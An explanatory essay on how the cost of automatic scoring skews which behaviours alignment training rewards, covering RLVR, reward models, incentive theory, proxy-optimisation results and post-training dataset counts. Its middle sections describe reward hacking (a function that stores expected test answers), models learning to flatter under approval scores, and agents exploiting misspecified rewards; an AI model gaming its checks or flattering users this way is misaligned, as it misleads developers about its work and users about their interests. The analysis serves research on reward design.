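# How the availability of automatic metrics distorts which behaviours alignment training targets

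## How post-training works and where automatic scores enter

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment. The result, called a base model, continues documents instead of answering people. Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the model useful and well behaved. Alignment training is the part of post-training that shapes conduct, such as following instructions, being honest and avoiding harm.

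Almost all post-training relies on some way of telling good outputs from bad ones, and some ways take far more time and money than others. A program can check a sum almost instantly, but finding out whether a piece of advice left someone better off takes months and may never give a clear answer. Developers may therefore mostly train the behaviours they can score quickly and cheaply, and give other behaviours less training than they deserve or train them towards something slightly different. Much of the worry concerns automatic metrics, which are programs or models that score an output without a person judging it.

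### Three ways of training a base model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups post-training into three methods. One of these is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by imitation. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with more quiz questions, because documents that contain one such question often contain others. After fine-tuning on questions and answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

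Preference training suits requests with no single right answer, such as a request to explain opportunity cost. People, or another model, compare two explanations and mark the better one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since the rater only had to prefer it to the alternative. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

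Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final number from the model's answer, compares it with 77, and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training samples several answers to each question, shifts the model towards the ones that scored 1, and repeats. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented set of models, named the method. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, attributes its appeal to avoiding both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them.

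The balance between these methods has shifted. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 used roughly 10,000 written examples and then relied on human comparisons. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularised RLVR in early 2025, used about 5% as many processor hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and Lambert says that share is growing at the leading companies. Recipes in 2026 often have many rounds, and some developers train separate specialist models and then combine their skills in a single model.

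Automatic scores enter at all three stages. This is easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI released their data and code. For fine-tuning, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, took Python answers from another company's model and kept the ones that passed test cases written by yet another model. For the preference training of their reasoning model, they paired answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one and treated the strong model's answer as the better, without asking anyone to compare them. In reinforcement learning, an algebra program compares maths answers with a key, code runs against test cases, and small functions check whether a reply obeys the constraints in its prompt. A judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, gives open-ended chat replies a mark between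 0 and 1. The team also tried candidate versions on informal questions before choosing one, but they built the reinforcement-learning dataset so that a program or model could score every task in it.

### What a score costs

The table ranks eight ways of scoring by rough cost per output. The figures are orders of magnitude, and neighbouring rows overlap.

| Way of scoring | Rough cost per output | Example of what it can score |
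|---|---|---|
| String match | Practically nothing | A sum with a known answer |
| Format checker | Practically nothing | A reply under 100 words |
| Unit test | A little computing time | Code that works on chosen inputs |
| Reward model | One pass through a model | Which explanation raters would favour |
| Judge model with a rubric | $0.001 to $0.40 | Whether a reply covers the points on a list |
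| Crowd worker | $0.08 to $10 | Whether a comment is hateful |
| Expert | $16 to $1,000 or more | The quality of a legal brief |
| Later outcome | No meaningful price per output | Whether advice served the user |

Unit tests require the most resources of the program checks. Ettinger and colleagues found that testing a single program could take hundreds of megabytes of memory, more than their own machines had available, so they rented cloud servers. A person or a model also has to write the tests.

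A reward model is cheap to run, but it is usually trained on human comparisons, which are expensive. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while the same judgement from a language model costs under a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. Human comparisons also become less useful as the model changes, because they work best on answers from a recent version of the same model.

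The difference in cost between people and models is smaller on simple labelling jobs. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost a tenth of a cent. But *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated a cost per example of a quarter of a cent for a model run on one's own hardware and 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro, not far from the 41 pence for three crowd workers' labels combined. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd judgements about the word "they" cost 41 cents per example, or 93 cents per usable example after unreliable annotators' work was discarded.

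A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one and combines into a score. Rubrics add a cost because someone must write the list, often a new one for each prompt. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers commonly assume a rubric is cheap to reuse once experts have written it. The study collected 3,069 judgements of legal work from practising lawyers and valued their time at about $48,500, or some $16 a judgement, with hourly rates between $125 and $1,000. A medical judgement can cost far more, because *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that sometimes take several hours.

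Outcomes that appear months later are hard to turn into automatic scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and received 439 responses to a follow-up about a year later. Even a complete follow-up would describe a year of someone's life, which makes it hard to credit or blame any single chatbot reply, and by then the company has probably replaced the model. Outcomes can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues use the example of court filings, where a strong brief may lose because the facts were bad and a weak one may win because the law was clear.

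Reinforcement learning needs a large number of scores, so the cost of each one matters a great deal. Before training their smaller reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues had it attempt each candidate prompt eight times so they could drop those that were already easy for it. Eight attempts at each of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the final set come to about 840,000 outputs. Scoring them would cost $8,400 at a cent each, $840,000 at a dollar each, and over $13 million at the lawyers' rate. By the team's own estimate, the computing for the larger model's entire training, from raw text to finished product, cost about $2.75 million. Human scoring is also slow. A step of reinforcement learning took the team around 1,000 seconds, while human annotators in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* needed one to two hours per hundred examples.

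How easily a behaviour can be scored automatically depends partly on how faithfully a developer wants the score to reflect it. Correct sums and replies under 100 words are easy to score because a program can check exactly what the developer wants. Refusals of dangerous requests are harder. A string match can find the words "I can't help with that", and a judge model can usually detect whether a reply gave help anyway, but deciding whether a chemistry answer is dangerous may take a chemist. The developer also needs a second score on harmless requests, or the model can do well by refusing everything.

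Admitting uncertainty is also easy to score automatically in some respects and hard in others. A program can easily detect the phrase "I'm not sure", and on questions with known answers it can check whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It can't do this on open questions, which have no answer key. The simplest verifiable reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, even discourages admitting uncertainty. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never scores worse. Whether advice serves the user a year later is hardest to score, because the scores available when the advice is given measure other things, such as whether the user liked it.

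### From cheap scores to changed models

The claim that cheap metrics distort alignment training is really a chain of four claims:

1. Some behaviours are much cheaper to score than others.
2. Developers therefore collect more tasks for those behaviours.
3. Training therefore rewards those behaviours more.
4. The model therefore changes there, and changes less elsewhere.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false, and they need different evidence. To count as cheap to score, a behaviour must have a score that costs little and agrees with what a careful person would conclude about the same output. Without that agreement, the score measures something else. Studies that correlate metrics with human judgement help test this.

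For task collection, the natural evidence is a count of what training datasets contain, but a count doesn't show why developers chose those tasks. Maths and code are easy to check, but they are also useful, and training on them may work well. Ettinger and colleagues gave maths and instruction following slightly more weight because training on them seemed the most effective, and they found no benefit from an automatic checker for puzzles. Developers' explanations help to separate ease of checking from these other motives. Finding cases where developers added tasks after a new scorer for them appeared would help even more.

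A developer may collect tasks without using them for reward, either only training the model to imitate example answers or keeping the tasks back for testing. The parts of the training recipe that matter here are which scorer supplies the reward, how many prompts it scores, and how much of the training uses it.

Whether the model then changes mainly in the rewarded behaviours is a causal question, so answering it requires experiments that start from one model, vary the reward, and measure unrewarded behaviours too. Training on rewarded behaviours can make unrewarded ones better or worse, an effect called transfer, and published results are mixed. *Tulu 3* reported targeted gains on benchmarks such as grade-school maths while performance on other tasks held steady. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists side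 effects that include less willingness to abstain from answering and confidence that matches accuracy poorly. If transfer were reliably strong and beneficial, developers could train on whatever was easy to score and the neglected behaviours would improve anyway.

### Omission, substitution and reward hacking

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give advice that still serves users a year later, but has no practical way to score that. It might leave the behaviour out of training (omission), or it might train on a stand-in that it can score (substitution), such as the thumbs-up button, which users press within seconds of reading a reply. Counting the tasks in the dataset can reveal an omission. A substitution is harder to spot because the dataset does contain tasks labelled "helpfulness" or "safety", so finding it requires comparing the score with the behaviour it stands for.

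Both are choices that developers make about what to train. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score on a task they have already chosen, in a way they did not intend. For example, one task in Lambert's book is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that only stores the three expected answers passes every test. The developer picked a sensible task and wanted working code, so nothing was omitted or swapped at the planning stage, and better tests would fix the problem. The boundary is sometimes unclear. If a model trained on user approval learns to flatter, one can blame either how the model earned its score or the decision to use approval.

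Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The law describes substitution well. For example, thumbs-up ratings may track good advice until a model is trained hard to raise them. Lambert describes a common pattern of this kind, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls. The law describes omission poorly, because there is no measure for training to distort. Explaining omission requires an account of how effort is divided between work that earns a reward and work that does not.

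## What incentive theory predicts when only some qualities are rewarded

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of how people divide their effort when an employer can measure only part of their work. In its model, an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) who has several tasks, or one task with several qualities, and pays according to the results the employer can observe.

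Their main example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of drilling the basics that standardised exams cover. Both effects are possible, because pay can raise a worker's total effort and move effort from one task to another.

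### How pay for one task affects another

Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each point of test score. The teacher increases each kind of effort until doing more is no longer worth the extra time and fatigue. Teaching higher-order thinking earns no bonus, so the teacher does only as much of it as they would do unpaid.

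The best bonus depends on whether work on one task makes the other harder. If the test measures basic skills without error, it is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. C₂₂ is how quickly work on thinking skills becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on basic skills adds to that tiredness. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1, the full value of the effort. If the tasks compete for the same hours and the ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.6, the best bonus falls to 0.4, even though the test is perfectly accurate. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.6, the best bonus rises to 1.6. If the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is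 smaller.

In the extreme case, the worker cares only about total effort, not which task it goes on, so any bonus for the measured task draws all the effort to that task. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finished on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job with none of these is worthless even if it finishes on time, and prove that the best contract is then a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. A bonus would lead the contractor to neglect everything except punctuality, which would make the job worthless. Under a fixed price, the contractor still does as much work as they are happy to do without a bonus, and divides it as the owner asks.

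The proof relies on people doing some good work without extra pay. Reinforcement learning has no real equivalent of asking a contented worker to divide their time sensibly. A model does have habits from pretraining and fine-tuning, and removing a reward for maths might protect them, but it wouldn't improve them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies other than weaker pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong bonus for the first doesn't draw effort away from the other tasks. Employers can also restrict activities that compete for the worker's attention. Some AI developers train separate specialist models, which is a little like dividing the tasks between workers, but they then combine the specialists, which reunites the tasks.

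Some evidence from firms fits the theory. Among American electronics companies, difficulty in measuring one person's sales was the best predictor that a company would employ sales staff directly instead of using independent agents on commission. But this is evidence about which contracts firms choose. Testing whether workers shift effort away from unrewarded work requires measuring that work too.

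### A test on family doctors

In 2004 the UK tied up to a quarter of family doctors' income to a list of targets called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. In a 2011 *BMJ* paper, *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues analysed what happened to care on and off the list, using the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices in England. They began with 428 possible measures of good care and kept 42 that they could track consistently, 23 of them rewarded and 19 not. These covered both measurement, such as recording a patient's blood pressure, and prescribing, such as giving flu vaccines.

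For each measure, they extended the trend from the three years before the scheme and compared it with what doctors did. The table gives the average difference from that trend in percentage points.

| Type of care | Rewarded? | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Yes | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Measurement | No | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing | Yes | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing | No | −0.9 | −1.7 |

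In the first year, rewarded care rose sharply and unrewarded care barely changed. By the third year, unrewarded care of both types was significantly below its trend. For example, 54% of patients with peripheral arterial disease had a cholesterol reading on record, compared with a projected 64%. However, doctors recorded the weight of patients with osteoarthritis more often than projected, although this was also unrewarded.

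Unrewarded measurement still rose by about six points between the first and third years, but more slowly than before, so "below trend" does not mean that care got worse. The estimate of neglect therefore depends on the projections, some of which were steep. The share of heart disease patients with a blood sugar reading rose from 28% to 53% in the two years to 2002–03, which implied 96% by 2006–07. The actual figure was 86%, and some slowdown near the ceiling seems likely with or without the scheme. Doran and colleagues used a statistical transformation to reduce this problem and confirmed that the first two years predicted the third quite well, though that is a short test for a four-year projection. The scheme also started everywhere at once, so there were no unpaid practices for comparison.

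Five of the six largest gains were for recording whether patients smoked. Doctors may already have been asking without writing down the answer, so these gains may reflect better record-keeping rather than a change in care.

In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme, 11 of which had enough data for a numerical summary. In those 11, the median gain in rewarded care was 6.1 points after one year and 0.7 after three. The median unrewarded measure was unchanged after one year and 1.9 points below trend after three, but all 19 unrewarded measures came from Doran and colleagues, so the review doesn't independently confirm the decline. Some of the other studies found "halo effects", in which rewarding an activity for one group of patients went along with improvement for patients outside the scheme.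 One example was advice on giving up smoking.

The evidence from doctors fits the direction the theory predicts, but the neglect was small, far less than that of the contractor who abandons quality altogether. Doctors presumably care about patients and answer to professional standards. The scheme's designers also set a long list of targets, partly to prevent a narrow focus.

### Optimising an incomplete list

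A machine that follows a score may lack such scruples. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case mathematically. It describes the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. A designer gives a machine a proxy, or stand-in score, that depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Every attribute has a minimum value and uses some of a shared resource, which limits the possible combinations.

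Their Theorem 1 concerns any continuous proxy that rises whenever a named attribute rises. If the machine keeps improving this proxy and the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a website ranks posts using a proxy that includes advertising revenue but not the wellbeing of the community, and that the machine has finished optimizing while wellbeing is still above its minimum. The machine could then lower wellbeing slightly, which frees some of the shared resource, and use that resource to raise revenue. The new state is possible and has a higher score, which contradicts the assumption that the machine had finished.

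Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website with four attributes: revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and wellbeing. The total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A machine that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the others. If it started from the best state, its score (revenue plus engagement) would rise from 10 to 14.1, while the total value would fall from 20 to 14.1, a drop of almost 30%.

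Theorem 1 doesn't establish harm by itself, because some attributes may be worth sacrificing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for harm. Roughly, every extreme state must be either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum of an unnamed attribute must be low enough. Steadily diminishing returns help satisfy the first condition. Under these conditions, the loss eventually happens whichever J attributes the designer names, and it has no upper limit if the minimum can be arbitrarily low.

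The results depend on several assumptions:

- All the attributes compete for one limited resource.
- The machine can lower any attribute without lowering the others.
- The person always prefers more of every attribute.
- The score ignores the unnamed attributes completely.
- The machine optimises as far as it can, and nobody changes the score along the way.

Post-training violates at least the last of these assumptions, since developers stop after a limited number of steps, test the model and adjust the tasks. The second assumption may fail too. Training a model to check its arithmetic might make it more careful elsewhere, in which case it couldn't become less careful in general without also scoring lower on arithmetic.

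Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two main remedies. One is to make the machine leave the unnamed attributes as they were, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. They concede this is difficult when the list of things to protect is long and partly unknown. The other is to revise the score regularly. At each check, the person names the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use, lets the machine run briefly, then chooses again. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between checks. Combining the two remedies can, in theory, reach the best possible state.

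Regular revision resembles post-training in several rounds, except that the person in the incentive model can see the level of every attribute at every check. Developers lack this information for behaviours that are hard to score, so they might keep revising the mix of maths and code without noticing that advice had become worse.

### Other ways for a score to go wrong

A complete list of attributes doesn't solve the problem either, because the score still depends on how they are weighted against each other. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier model to scores that reward every attribute a person values but trade them off at different rates than the person does.

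Suppose a person's value is 2a + b, but a machine maximizes the score a + 2b. If a and b must add up to 1, the person wants all a, worth 2, and the machine delivers all b, worth 1. If the limit is instead that a² + b² can't exceed 1, the best state is worth 2.24 and the machine's choice is worth 1.79. The same mistake in the weights loses half the value under the first limit and a fifth under the second.

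Cross and colleagues' theorem covers any bounded set of possible states. A state is efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. For any level of value below the best, some score that rises with every attribute will drive value down to that level or lower exactly when an efficient state that bad exists. They illustrate this with a machine that runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible with the cheapest ingredients is efficient, because satisfaction can't rise without fewer meals, so some score that rewards both attributes leads to that state.

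The theorem shows only that such scores exist. Cross and colleagues say that estimating how likely they are would require assumptions about which scores training tends to produce. The machine still ends in an efficient state, and they consider the set-ups that lead it to the worst state rather unnatural. Still, the result matters for rubrics, because a rubric can list every quality of a good answer without settling how many points each deserves.

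Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divided faulty rewards into three types. Their examples are about traffic, and the right-hand column adds a possible counterpart in post-training.

| Fault | Traffic example | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Counting commute time but giving too little weight to the acceleration that causes emissions | A rubric with too many points for politeness |
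| Wrong concept | Rewarding average speed when the aim is short commutes | Thumbs-up ratings in place of good advice |
| Wrong scope | Monitoring speed only on highways, which pushes congestion into local streets | Checking honesty only on questions with known answers |

Rewarding the wrong concept is a form of substitution. Giving qualities the wrong weights becomes omission when a quality's weight is zero. A reward with the wrong scope omits part of a behaviour, and a count of tasks can miss that omission.

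Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID policy, blood sugar control and a video game. Four of the rewards used the wrong concept, four used the wrong weights, and one had the wrong scope. The researchers trained agents of different sizes on each and also tracked the true reward. As agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases: three with the wrong concept, one with the wrong weights, and the one with the wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the types of fault, but they show that a faulty reward can be harmless.

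In one of the traffic simulations, where cars joined a highway from a ramp, the reward was average speed. Small models let the cars merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger models stopped a car on the ramp, which sped up highway traffic but left the people in that car stuck. A reward can fail this way even when it looks good beforehand, since the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the settings.

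Substitution can be especially harmful when the stand-in is a step towards the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an agent that moves between three states. It waits in the first with no reward, passes through the second for a reward of −1, and reaches the goal in the third, after which it has to wait again. If the goal is worth 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 a step. Suppose the score mistakenly gives 5 points for the middle state because people approve of progress towards the goal. The agent can then stay there and collect 5 points a step, while a full cycle earns only about 1 point a step. It therefore never goes on to the goal, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible result.

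This can happen when the agent cannot return to the goal often but can stay at the stand-in indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues proved the result only for this three-state example, though they expect the problem to occur more widely. They also argue that ordinary preference data can easily lead to this mistake. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may conclude that she likes vegetables and cook more of them, when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

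### How transfer changes the loss

All these models leave open how much neglect costs, and a small example shows why that is difficult to say in general. Suppose a developer has one unit of training effort. A share m goes to a quality that a program can check, and the remaining 1 − m goes to one that it can't. Both have diminishing returns, so the total value is:

2√m + 2√(1 − m)

An even split is best, with a value of 2.83. Rewarding only the checked quality leads to m = 1, which has a value of 2, so the loss is 0.83, or 29% of the maximum.

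Now suppose that a share t of the checked effort also helps the unchecked quality. The value becomes:

2√m + 2√(1 − m + tm)

With t = 0.25, the best split puts about 76% of the effort into the checked quality and is worth 3.06. Rewarding only the checked quality is worth 3, so the loss shrinks to about 0.06.

| Transfer t | Best split | Only the checked quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
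| 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 3.06 | 3.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 0 |

When t is above about 0.38, there is no loss, because effort on the checked quality improves the unchecked one so much that working on the unchecked one directly isn't worthwhile.

The square roots make transfer look particularly powerful, because the first improvements in a neglected quality add the most value. But the pattern also holds under the harsher assumption that the two qualities multiply, so that a model with none of the unchecked quality is worthless, like the late-stage contractor who is punctual and careless. The value is then √m × √(1 − m + tm). Rewarding only the checked quality loses all of the achievable value when t is 0, but about 13% when t is 0.25.

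The size of the harm therefore depends heavily on transfer, which the theory does not determine. There is also no reason to expect t to be the same for every behaviour. Training on maths might help a great deal with logic puzzles but little with admitting ignorance. Transfer can also be negative, so only experiments can show which unrewarded behaviours are at risk.

### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

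In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano presents the broadest version of this worry. He argues that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe without any sudden takeover by a malicious machine. Goals that are easy to measure are already easier to pursue than others, and machine learning widens the gap because a system can improve quickly wherever its performance is scored. As such systems do more of the world's work, society pursues the measurable goals beyond the point where they still match what people want.

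Measurable goals plausibly have an advantage already, and the British doctors did respond quickly to targets, but institutions don't always strongly reward what they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when good measures exist by arguing that employers avoid rewarding measured work so that employees don't neglect the work that isn't measured.

Whether machine learning widens the gap is less certain. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output, which favours goals that are easy to check. But supervised fine-tuning needs only good examples, and people can often write a kind or tactful reply without being able to define a score for one. Judge models can also score things that no program could check before. This narrows the gap if their scores are accurate, but otherwise it gives developers more goals that look measurable and more chances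 for substitution.

Measurable goals advance at the expense of the rest only if the goals compete for something scarce or a score stops tracking its goal when models are optimised for it, so even a wide gap would not mean that this is happening. Pan and colleagues found that scores stopped tracking their goals in a little over half of their cases, and more often in larger models, which gives some support to the idea that the problem gets worse as systems improve.

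The argument also holds only if people fail to correct the incentives. The British scheme is a mildly encouraging precedent, since the authorities removed many of its targets in 2014 and Scotland abandoned its payments in 2016. But these changes came ten to twelve years after the scheme began, and Doran and colleagues' evidence of neglect appeared only after seven. AI developers replace their models much faster, so they can fix mistakes sooner, but they may also release several generations before anyone has measured the long-term effects of the first.

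### Whether training has a limited budget

A teacher has limited time, and the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof has a fixed resource to divide. A reader could fairly object that a language model in training has no such limit. It doesn't get tired, a developer can add honesty tasks without removing any maths, and one change to the model may improve both. If nothing is scarce, rewarding maths would leave honesty unchanged instead of driving it to a minimum.

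One reply is that a model has limited capacity. All its behaviours share the same finite set of parameters, so an adjustment that improves one can disturb another. How much this matters is unclear, but it probably matters less for large models, which already have a very wide range of skills, than for small ones.

Computing power is also limited, so using more of a training run's steps for code leaves fewer for everything else. But this limit is mostly financial, since the developer can buy extra training if it is worth enough. The limit therefore explains why a developer might give a behaviour low priority better than it explains why the developer would leave it out for good.

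Staff time seems the most serious constraint. Someone has to design the tasks for a new behaviour, write the rubrics or tests, and check whether the scores actually measure that behaviour. Much of this work is already done for maths problems with known answers, but not for giving good long-term advice.

Some behaviours conflict even when resources are plentiful. A model can't both guess an answer and decline to guess, so a reward that favours guessing directly discourages admitting ignorance. More capacity or computing power wouldn't remove this conflict, so the developer would have to change the reward.

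The multitask model fits the people who build the training data better than it fits the language model. They have limited hours and several goals, some of which produce visible results sooner than others. Researchers judged by benchmark scores are in much the same position as teachers paid by test results. They may leave a behaviour out of the training data, however much spare capacity the language model has to learn it.

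## What published post-training datasets contain

If ease of scoring decides what developers collect, their datasets should contain many tasks that a program can check and few that need judgement. Most companies publish too little to test this, but four recent reports give at least some of the task counts. Ettinger and colleagues list every source in the post-training data of Olmo 3. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the software company JetBrains built for programmers. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger general model from the Korean company SK Telecom. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon post-trained a base model that another company had released.

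### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 has two main versions. Think reasons at length before answering, while Instruct answers directly and suits everyday use. The table shows each category's share of the data at each stage, calculated from the published counts and rounded. Think's fine-tuning figures are for the smaller of its two sizes.

| Category | Think: fine-tuning | Think: preference | Think: reinforcement | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: preference | Instruct: reinforcement |
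|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 38% | 10% | 29% | 13% | 10% | 37% |
| Code | 30% | 12% | 22% | 15% | 16% | 12% |
| Format constraints | 16% | 11% | 29% | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| Puzzles and similar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| General chat | 4% | 21% | 20% | 14% | 12% | 29% |
| Safety | 4% | 6% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Everything else | 9% | 40% | 0% | 24% | 35% | 0% |

Format constraints are instructions such as a word limit. "Everything else" includes science questions, other languages, tool use and older mixed collections.

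Think's reinforcement-learning set has 104,869 prompts in four categories, none of them safety: 30,186 on format constraints, 30,186 on maths, 23,110 on code and 21,387 on general chat. Programs score the responses to the format, maths and code prompts, which make up 80% of the set.

The chat category is also less open-ended than its name suggests. A third of it consists of college exam questions with objective answers, and another third comes from an older fine-tuning set from which the team extracted reference answers. The judge model can compare replies to these prompts with the reference. The remaining 7,129 prompts, 7% of the whole set, come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. These seem to be the only prompts that the judge scores without a reference.

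Ettinger and colleagues also used an automatic metric to help choose which chat prompts to keep in the older fine-tuning set. They had a small model answer each prompt eight times and measured how many words its answers shared with the reference answer. They dropped prompts with very low or very high average overlap to remove noisy and overly difficult ones. But two good pieces of advice can share few words, so this filter may also have removed some of the most open-ended requests.

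Although Instruct is meant for everyday use, programs score the responses to 71% of its 171,950 reinforcement-learning prompts. Maths makes up a larger share of the prompts than it does for Think. Chat's share is also larger, mostly because code's is smaller.

Comparing the stages gives a rough test of whether the need for a score drives the choice of tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a score, but fine-tuning on example answers doesn't. If that need is the main reason developers choose checkable tasks, those tasks should take up more of the reinforcement-learning data than of the fine-tuning data. They do for Instruct, where maths, code, format constraints and puzzles account for 56% of the fine-tuning examples and 71% of the reinforcement-learning prompts. For Think, the figures are 83% and 80%, so checkable tasks already dominated the fine-tuning data. Automatic checking played a part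 in that stage too, because the team used programs to discard wrong answers to code and format tasks. But Think is supposed to be good at reasoning, which probably explains much of its maths and code regardless of how easy those tasks are to score.

The preference data is the most varied, with checkable tasks making up only 33% for Think and 42% for Instruct. Safety also has its largest share here, with 11,881 of Think's 200,000 prompts and 26,671 of Instruct's 259,922.

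A safety prompt in this data doesn't necessarily make the trained model safer, however, because Think's pairs always favour the stronger model's answer over the weaker one's. If both models refused a dangerous request, training on the pair mainly improves how the model words its refusals. If the stronger model helped and the weaker one refused, it trains the model to help with dangerous requests. The count shows how many dangerous or borderline requests the team included, but not how often the safer answer was the preferred one.

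### Three recipes from 2026

Mellum 2 comes closest to confining reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers. Kojic and colleagues trained two versions, each on about 260,000 prompts.

| Category | Version that answers directly | Version that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23% | 28% |
| Code | 22% | 22% |
| Instruction following | 19% | 21% |
| Tool use | 14% | 12% |
| Logic puzzles and similar reasoning | 13% | 13% |
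| Multiple-choice knowledge | 9% | 4% |

Neither version has a category for chat or safety. Kojic and colleagues write that a program can unambiguously check the answer to every prompt, although their scoring system also includes a judge model for free-form answers. They did include refusals and other safe responses in the fine-tuning data, but don't report what share of the data these make up.

Maths is the largest category in both versions, which is surprising for a model aimed at programmers. The category overlaps with coding, since some of the maths problems require the model to write and run Python, but the mix clearly doesn't just match what programmers ask for.

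JetBrains also built a set of practical coding tasks, such as debugging from an error report or making a program more secure, in twelve languages. Each task has a set of tests, and the reward is the fraction that pass. These tasks had no automatic score until someone wrote the tests, so whether a task can be scored automatically depends partly on how much work a developer is willing to do.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always target maths and code. Baek and colleagues left both out of this stage when training A.X K2, judging other abilities better suited to it. Their roughly 100,000 prompts cover instruction following, human preference, tool use and, in the later rounds, safety. They don't say how many prompts are in each category.

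The safety group includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A judge model assesses each reply on nine dimensions, which cover harms such as hate and illegal activity, and whether the reply is informative. The reward depends on an overall rating of harm, so the model can't do well just by refusing. The group also contains questions about the model's own identity, which have little to do with harm.

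So a developer can give conduct a prominent place in reinforcement learning, but A.X K2's training still relies on automatic scores throughout. Programs check format constraints and simple tool calls, and judge models score most of the rest. This fits the idea that developers train what they can score easily, though it doesn't show that the team added safety tasks because a judge model had become available.

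In fine-tuning, by contrast, safety examples make up only 0.88% of A.X K2's data, a much smaller share than in Olmo 3. But A.X K2 has a whole group of safety data in reinforcement learning, while Olmo 3 has safety data only in its first two stages. Which model appears to have more safety data therefore depends on which stage is counted.

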